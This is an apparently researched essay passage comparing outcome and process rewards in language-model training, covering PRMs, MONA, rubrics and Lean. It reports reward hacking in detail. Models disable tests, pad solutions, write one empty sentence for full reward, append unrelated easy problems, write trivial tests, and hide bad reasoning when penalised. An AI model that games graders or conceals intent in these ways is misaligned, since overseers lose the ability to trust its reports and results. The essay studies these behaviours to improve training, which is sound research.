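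Nobody has settled whether outcome rewards would produce reward-seeking if the tests had been sound from the start. An experiment could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with exploitable tests and one with sound tests, and measure reward-seeking in both at several stages. Until someone does that, the evidence best supports the narrower claim that models trained on outcome rewards learn to exploit flaws in their graders when honest work earns less reward. In coding, developers have not been able to remove those flaws in advance.

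### Was maths the mild case?

DeepMind predicted that outcomes would be a better guide to good behaviour in maths than elsewhere, and this holds up well for this kind of gaming. The clear cases of models attacking their graders come from coding and other agent tasks. The usual fault in maths is the false positive, which is common on competition problems and still serious, though milder than an attack on the grader.

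Whether a task involves maths or coding may matter less than what the model can see and change. METR's two rates for o3 differ by a factor of 40, though both come from software and research tasks. An agent solving maths problems on a computer that held the answer key would have the same opportunity to cheat as a coding agent. A coding model that never saw its tests and submitted a single program to a separate machine would have few opportunities. Maths has been safe partly because developers usually give the model nothing to tamper with.

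The coding evidence doesn't cover DeepMind's example of a harder case, an assistant that nudges its users towards simple requests. Developers can notice and fix a skipped test, but they have no comparable way to fix a satisfaction score once the assistant has changed what its users want.

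## Would rewarding steps have worked better?

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and then gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Finally, the company writes that a learned judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training.

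DeepSeek agreed with OpenAI that process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished answers, but found that they weren't worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It gave no figures for the second claim, and said that its own failure doesn't mean the method can't work.

The third reason applies to any learned judge. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided outcome reward models as well as PRMs, and used fixed rules that compared answers with a reference or ran test cases. For helpfulness, where no such rule exists, it used a learned judge, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. So DeepSeek was choosing between rules and learned judges at least as much as between rewarding outcomes and rewarding reasoning steps. Avoiding learned judges limits process supervision more than outcome supervision,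 because nobody has a rule that checks the steps of ordinary written reasoning.

How a step is defined also affects the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 could count as one step or three, and a reward that counts steps will treat the two versions differently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that labels are ambiguous too, because a label can mean either that a step is correct or that it helps reach the answer. For example, writing 64 = 60 + 4 is correct but doesn't help simplify the fraction.

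### How models fool a step judge

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with a judge that comments on each step, marks it right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the answer. One of the rewards they tried was

$$r = 0.4\cdot\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the judge, and $y$ is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model learned to pad. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 during training, as it split simple additions into several steps.

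Training can magnify the small increase in reward that comes from padding a solution with extra steps. If one step is wrong, the reward is 0.979 for a 19-step solution and 0.990 for a 39-step one. The training algorithm takes each reward's difference from the average for attempts at the same problem and divides it by the standard deviation. Suppose the judge accepts the answer in all 16 attempts, each attempt has one wrong step, and half have 19 steps and half have 39. The padded solutions then get a weight of +1 and the shorter ones −1. Once a model usually gets a problem right, padding may be the main thing left for training to reinforce.

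Other ways of combining step scores led models to other tricks.

| How the judge's output became a reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Share of correct steps, plus a verdict | Split easy steps into more steps |
| Step scores divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |
| Sum of step scores | Write more planning and fewer steps that solve anything |
| Lowest step score | Write one empty sentence |
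| Verdict alone, with no rules on format | Append an unrelated problem that it could solve |

The first, second and last rows come from Rahman and colleagues. The third comes from *Stop Summation* (2025), which compares the resulting model to an armchair general. The fourth comes from *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026).

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, with rewards from a PRM that looks for the first wrong step. Within 100 rounds of training, the model's whole response was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, and accuracy had fallen to zero.

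That sentence contains no mistake, so even a perfect judge of correctness wouldn't mark it down for failing to solve the problem. Multiplying the step scores, as OpenAI did, has the same weakness. A solution with one step rated 0.99 scores higher than a solution with ten good steps rated 0.95 each, which scores about 0.60. This hardly mattered when OpenAI was choosing among GPT-4's finished solutions, because GPT-4 wasn't being rewarded for writing empty ones.

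With a second PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then took the trained model's solutions to other problems and reworded them without changing the maths. This removed 43% of the gain in score, so nearly half of the gain came from style.

The experiment makes PRMs look worse than they would on easier problems. Such a small model can hardly ever solve an AIME problem, so honest attempts had little chance of scoring as well as the tricks. *VeriGate* reports a fairer test, in which models trained on more ordinary maths problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on a PRM's scores then got 31% of grade-school problems right, against 71% for one trained on an answer check. For 7-billion-parameter models, the figures were 92.0% and 92.3%. The larger model may have had little left to learn from these problems, so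 it isn't clear that size protects against gaming.

The smaller model had learned to write solutions that scored well with the particular process reward model (PRM) used to train it. On a set of hard problems, its solutions averaged 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from a different one.

Some exploits rely on plain errors by the process reward model (PRM). Song, Song and colleagues (2025) show a PRM giving 0.973 to a step that requires a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5 (*Causal Reward Adjustment*). They were using the PRM to choose between solutions and had not trained a model against it, so errors like this exist before such training begins, and a model could learn to exploit them.

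In a small case study, *PAPO* (2026) describes a model that couldn't solve a hard problem and instead wrote a short, tidy solution to an easy one. This resembles the last row of the table, where the judge gave full marks for the extra problem and the model's accuracy on the real ones fell to nearly zero.

Fixing one exploit doesn't necessarily end the gaming. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training the judge in a different way eliminated the trivial answers, but the model then began putting its whole solution into one long step. OpenAI had seen the same pattern with unit tests.

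The problem also occurs outside maths. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) found that in agent tasks, the judge's scores kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. Using several judges trained on different parts of the data didn't help, because all their scores rose together. However, these judges estimated how likely an action was to lead to success, and the second PRM used by Tiwari and colleagues was of this kind too. So both results are evidence against learned judges in general more than against judging steps on their merits.

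### A rule for checking steps

Researchers can reward steps on grade-school problems without a learned judge. In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues compared each calculation a model wrote with the calculations in a human solution. They trained a model with only half a billion parameters under several rewards.

| Reward | Right answers (1,319 problems) | Valid reasoning (45 problems) | Average difference in length from the human solution |
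|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.0 steps |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.6 steps |
| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.5 steps |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.5 steps |

Rewarding only steps produced the most correct answers but the worst reasoning. The paper's table shows that process supervision made the steps less valid, although its abstract reports an improvement.

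The gain in accuracy is about five standard errors, so the choice of test problems doesn't explain it, although a second training run might give a different gap. The result for reasoning is much weaker, because 0.22 and 0.40 are 10 and 18 valid traces out of 45, a difference of just under two standard errors. These figures also include traces with wrong answers, which trace error excludes.

The reasoning might get worse because the rule checks that the calculations match but ignores the sentences between them. DeepMind's face-mask solution, in which there are "2 days in a day", would probably get full marks, because 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12 are the right calculations. In GPT-4o's classification of the errors, the traces from process-only training were often self-contradictory. They were also long, even though the reward penalized excessive length.

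Process supervision did better on accuracy in the comparison, because a worked solution contains more information than its final answer. But combining 10% process reward with 90% outcome reward gave an accuracy of 49.3%, lower than outcome reward alone.

### Wrong steps and bad intentions

OpenAI found in 2025 that when it penalised bad thoughts in a model's reasoning trace, the model hid them and continued to misbehave. Bowen Baker co-wrote both that work and the 2023 study in which OpenAI called process supervision safer.

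The two papers don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of text. A model that writes "Let's hack" and then disables the tests can leave out its statement of intent and still disable the tests. But a step in a derivation is part of the work. If a model deletes the line about cancelling the sixes, its claim that 16/64 equals 1/4 has no support, and a careful marker would reject that as a gap.

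This protection depends on the marker requiring a complete argument. A judge that looks only for false statements would accept the gap, just as it accepted the empty sentence. The protection also depends on the model needing its written steps. On some of the puzzles Yu and colleagues studied, the model's answers hardly depended on its written reasoning. Such a model could learn to write a clean derivation for the judge and get the answer some other way. Rewarding correct steps would then make the trace look better without changing how the model reaches its answers.

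### Approving actions before their results

MONA, the method behind DeepMind's test-writing and loan experiments, doesn't require anyone to read the model's thoughts. As in Karnofsky's version of process supervision, an overseer rates each action by how useful it seems likely to be, and training never passes back rewards from later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a$ that maximises

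$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{later rewards}\right],$$

whereas MONA looks for the action that maximises

$$r(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the current situation and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Approval can take the future into account, but only as the overseer predicts it.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 1 for being correct, and the model earns another 1 if the program passes them. The program passes the thorough tests half the time and the trivial ones every time. Under ordinary training, thorough tests are therefore worth 1.5 on average and trivial ones 2, so the model learns to write trivial tests. If the later reward doesn't count toward the test-writing step, both are worth 1 and trivial tests have no advantage. If the overseer also gives 0.3 for good coverage, thorough tests are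 worth 1.3 and the model learns to write those instead.

Farquhar and colleagues call the trivial tests a multi-step hack, because the extra reward comes from at least two steps that wouldn't produce it separately. Besides their experiments on test-writing and loan applications, they built a simple grid world where the intended behaviour is to score with one block. An agent trained in the ordinary way instead obstructs a camera and scores twice. Ordinary training produced a multi-step hack in all three settings, even though it also gave a reward at every step. MONA prevented the hack each time without anyone having to detect it.

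On the test-writing task, the MONA model earned less reward in training even though its code was better. It apparently performed worse there only because it missed the reward from cheating. More accurate predictions by the overseer led to better agents, but even noisy predictions worked well.

The real drawback of rewarding steps would appear where good strategies are hard to recognise, as with AlphaGo's move 37, which Farquhar and colleagues also cite. In early 2025, they didn't think this drawback was worth accepting, because the harm AI systems could do was still limited.

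MONA would remove a coding agent's delayed reward for disabling tests, as long as the developers treated the edit and the test run as separate steps. The reviewer would rate the edit on its own, and passing the tests later would not raise its rating. But honest edits would also get no extra reward for working, even though running a program is one of the best ways to find out whether an edit was good.

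### What outcome training achieved

Expectations had differed about how well process supervision would perform. Researchers at Ought feared that outcome-based training would "crush" it on performance. OpenAI hoped that better performance would lead developers to adopt process supervision, while Byrnes expected it to reduce performance slightly at first and a great deal later.

R1-Zero showed that outcome training can produce a strong reasoning model without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* explains the choice in terms that Sutton or Chung might have used, saying that human-defined patterns of reasoning may limit what a model discovers. But DeepSeek didn't publish a process-supervised run of the same size, so its results reveal little about what a well-designed step reward could have achieved.

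DeepSeek did accept a small alignment tax to make R1's reasoning more readable. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, sometimes English and Chinese, so for R1 the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward, which concerned the form of the reasoning and not its correctness, slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

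#### How much more data outcomes need

OpenAI had argued that step labels are more informative because they show where a solution went wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a limit on this advantage. The proof assumes that every step has its own reward, that the outcome reward is their sum, and that the training data cover the situations a good model would encounter. Learning from the totals instead of the separate rewards then multiplies the data needed by at most a polynomial in the number of steps.

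A model trained on outcome rewards gradually learns which kinds of step are good because it sees the same kinds in many solutions. Similarly, a shopper could work out the price of each item from the totals on enough receipts, provided that the receipts list different combinations of items.

A polynomial factor can still be large. The square of the number of steps is 100 for a ten-step solution and 10,000 for a hundred-step one. But answer checks cost almost nothing, so a developer can often afford much more outcome data. The theorem helps explain why outcome training could succeed without step labels.

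It doesn't address unsound reasoning, because its assumptions exclude false positives. An answer check gives full reward to the trace that cancels the sixes, even though one of its steps deserves none, so the outcome reward isn't the sum of the rewards the steps deserve. No amount of data about the answer to 16/64 would distinguish that trace from a sound one. That would take data on other fractions, because the trick fails on most of them.

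### A partial return to steps

Answer checks also have a weakness on hard problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. *VeriGate* found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of its training problems, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. This lack of signal has been a large part of the case for bringing back step judges, usually alongside the answer check.

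*VeriGate* uses the PRM only on problems where every attempt fails. Otherwise, the answer check alone decides the reward. Adding this restriction to the PRM-only training described above raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 31% to 71%. Averaged over six benchmarks, the complete method beat outcome-only training by about 3 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, in which solving one more AIME problem out of 30 counts as a 50% improvement.

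*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores on every problem but limits how much they can reward a wrong answer. In one example, a model had to find the largest possible value of an expression in four variables. It assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, but the correct answer is about 0.81. The solution read well, and the process reward model gave it 0.736. The method then subtracted 0.643, the average score of the wrong solutions to that problem, which left a bonus of 0.093.

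In this setup, the process reward model (PRM) ranks wrong solutions against each other but doesn't raise the reward for wrong solutions as a group. Accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems was 74.9%, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the benefit would hold at the scale where DeepSeek gave up on PRMs.

#### Letting a judge replace the answer check

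Rahman and colleagues went further and replaced the answer check. After adding format rules to stop the model from appending extra problems, they rewarded it using only the final verdict the judge gave after commenting on every step. With one attempt per problem, the model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, while one trained with the true answers averaged 43.9%. From their results for 16 attempts, I calculate averages of about 45% and 41%, so the difference isn't just due to a few lucky answers.

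Oddly, using a fallible judge worked better than using the true answers. DeepMind saw the same thing in 2022, and the explanation is probably similar: the judge rejects some solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The judge's written comments also mattered, since a judge that marked the steps without them produced a model that averaged only 44.1%.

No person labelled the steps, which avoided the labelling cost that had limited OpenAI to one attempt at its full process. Instead, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, or about a million checks in total, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The method also required training a judge twice the size of the model it would supervise. The money goes on computing instead of wages, but the method still costs far more than checking final answers.

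Showing the labelling model the right answer helped less than having it check each solution 16 times without the answer. On ProcessBench, a judge trained on single checks without the answer scored 63.9, one trained on labels made with the answer scored 66.4, and one trained on the repeated checks scored 67.5. Rahman and colleagues explain that a labelling model that could see the answer tended to pass flawed steps if the solution ended correctly and to fail sound ones if it didn't. This raises a question about OpenAI's older data, because OpenAI also showed its human labellers the answer, though people may not be affected in the same way.

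#### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good solution to a particular problem should do and the mistakes it should avoid, and a language model uses it to mark each attempt. Rubrics avoid some of the difficulty of labelling every step, but models can game them too.

Xie and colleagues tested a method that turns a rubric into a single score for the whole response. The score rewarded visible effort, such as checking one's work, so the model learned to rewrite and recheck its steps repeatedly. It did this in 48.1% of its attempts on AIME 2025, and often never finished.

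They then attached each rubric item to the step it concerned, and kept the rubric score separate from the reward for the right answer. Looping fell to 26.5% of attempts. The share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. According to their judge, every right answer from the new model had entirely sound reasoning. That is hard to believe, given that human annotators rejected a third of the right answers from the rubric-trained model that Mang and colleagues studied.

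#### When there is no answer to check

DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Such proofs usually have no final answer for a program to check, so DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its faults and score it. It then used the score to reward the proof-writing model.

The verifier could predict the right score for a proof while inventing faults in it, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the faults were real. It also rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work honestly, and used repeated checks to label new proofs as they became harder to judge. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

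This differs slightly from process supervision as OpenAI practised it in 2023, because each proof gets one score instead of a label for every step. But the score depends on whether the reasoning is sound, and it comes from the kind of learned judge that DeepSeek had avoided for R1. The example weakens the claim that reward hacking makes such judges unusable at scale, at least for a developer prepared to keep improving them.

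Ought had expected developers to switch to process supervision if outcome-trained systems caused trouble. In these examples, developers went back to judging steps mainly because answer checks gave too little information or didn't exist, and most kept the answer check wherever they had one.

### Proofs that a program can check

In a formal proof system such as Lean, the choice between rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps largely disappears. The model writes its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every inference follows from the system's rules and axioms and from results the kernel has already accepted. Rewarding only acceptance is outcome supervision, but a proof can't pass if any step it relies on is invalid.

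Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 uses the rule

$$\frac{10a+b}{10b+c} = \frac{a}{c},$$

with $a=1$, $b=6$ and $c=4$. A model that wanted to use this as a general rule in Lean would first have to prove it. It couldn't, because the rule is false. With $c=2$ it would turn 16/62 into 1/2. The model would have to find a valid argument for 16/64, such as dividing both numbers by 16. An answer check on ordinary text sees only 1/4 and accepts either route.

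The kernel also avoids DeepSeek's three objections to PRMs. The language defines what a step is, a fixed program decides whether it is valid, and there is no learned judge whose biases a model could exploit. An empty response fails because it doesn't prove the statement, and padding earns no extra reward.

The checker doesn't supervise what the model writes before the proof, and it can't verify whether the formal statement means what the user intended. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder unless the user specifies a different kind of number. 16/62 and 1/2 are therefore both zero, and Lean will accept a proof that they are equal.
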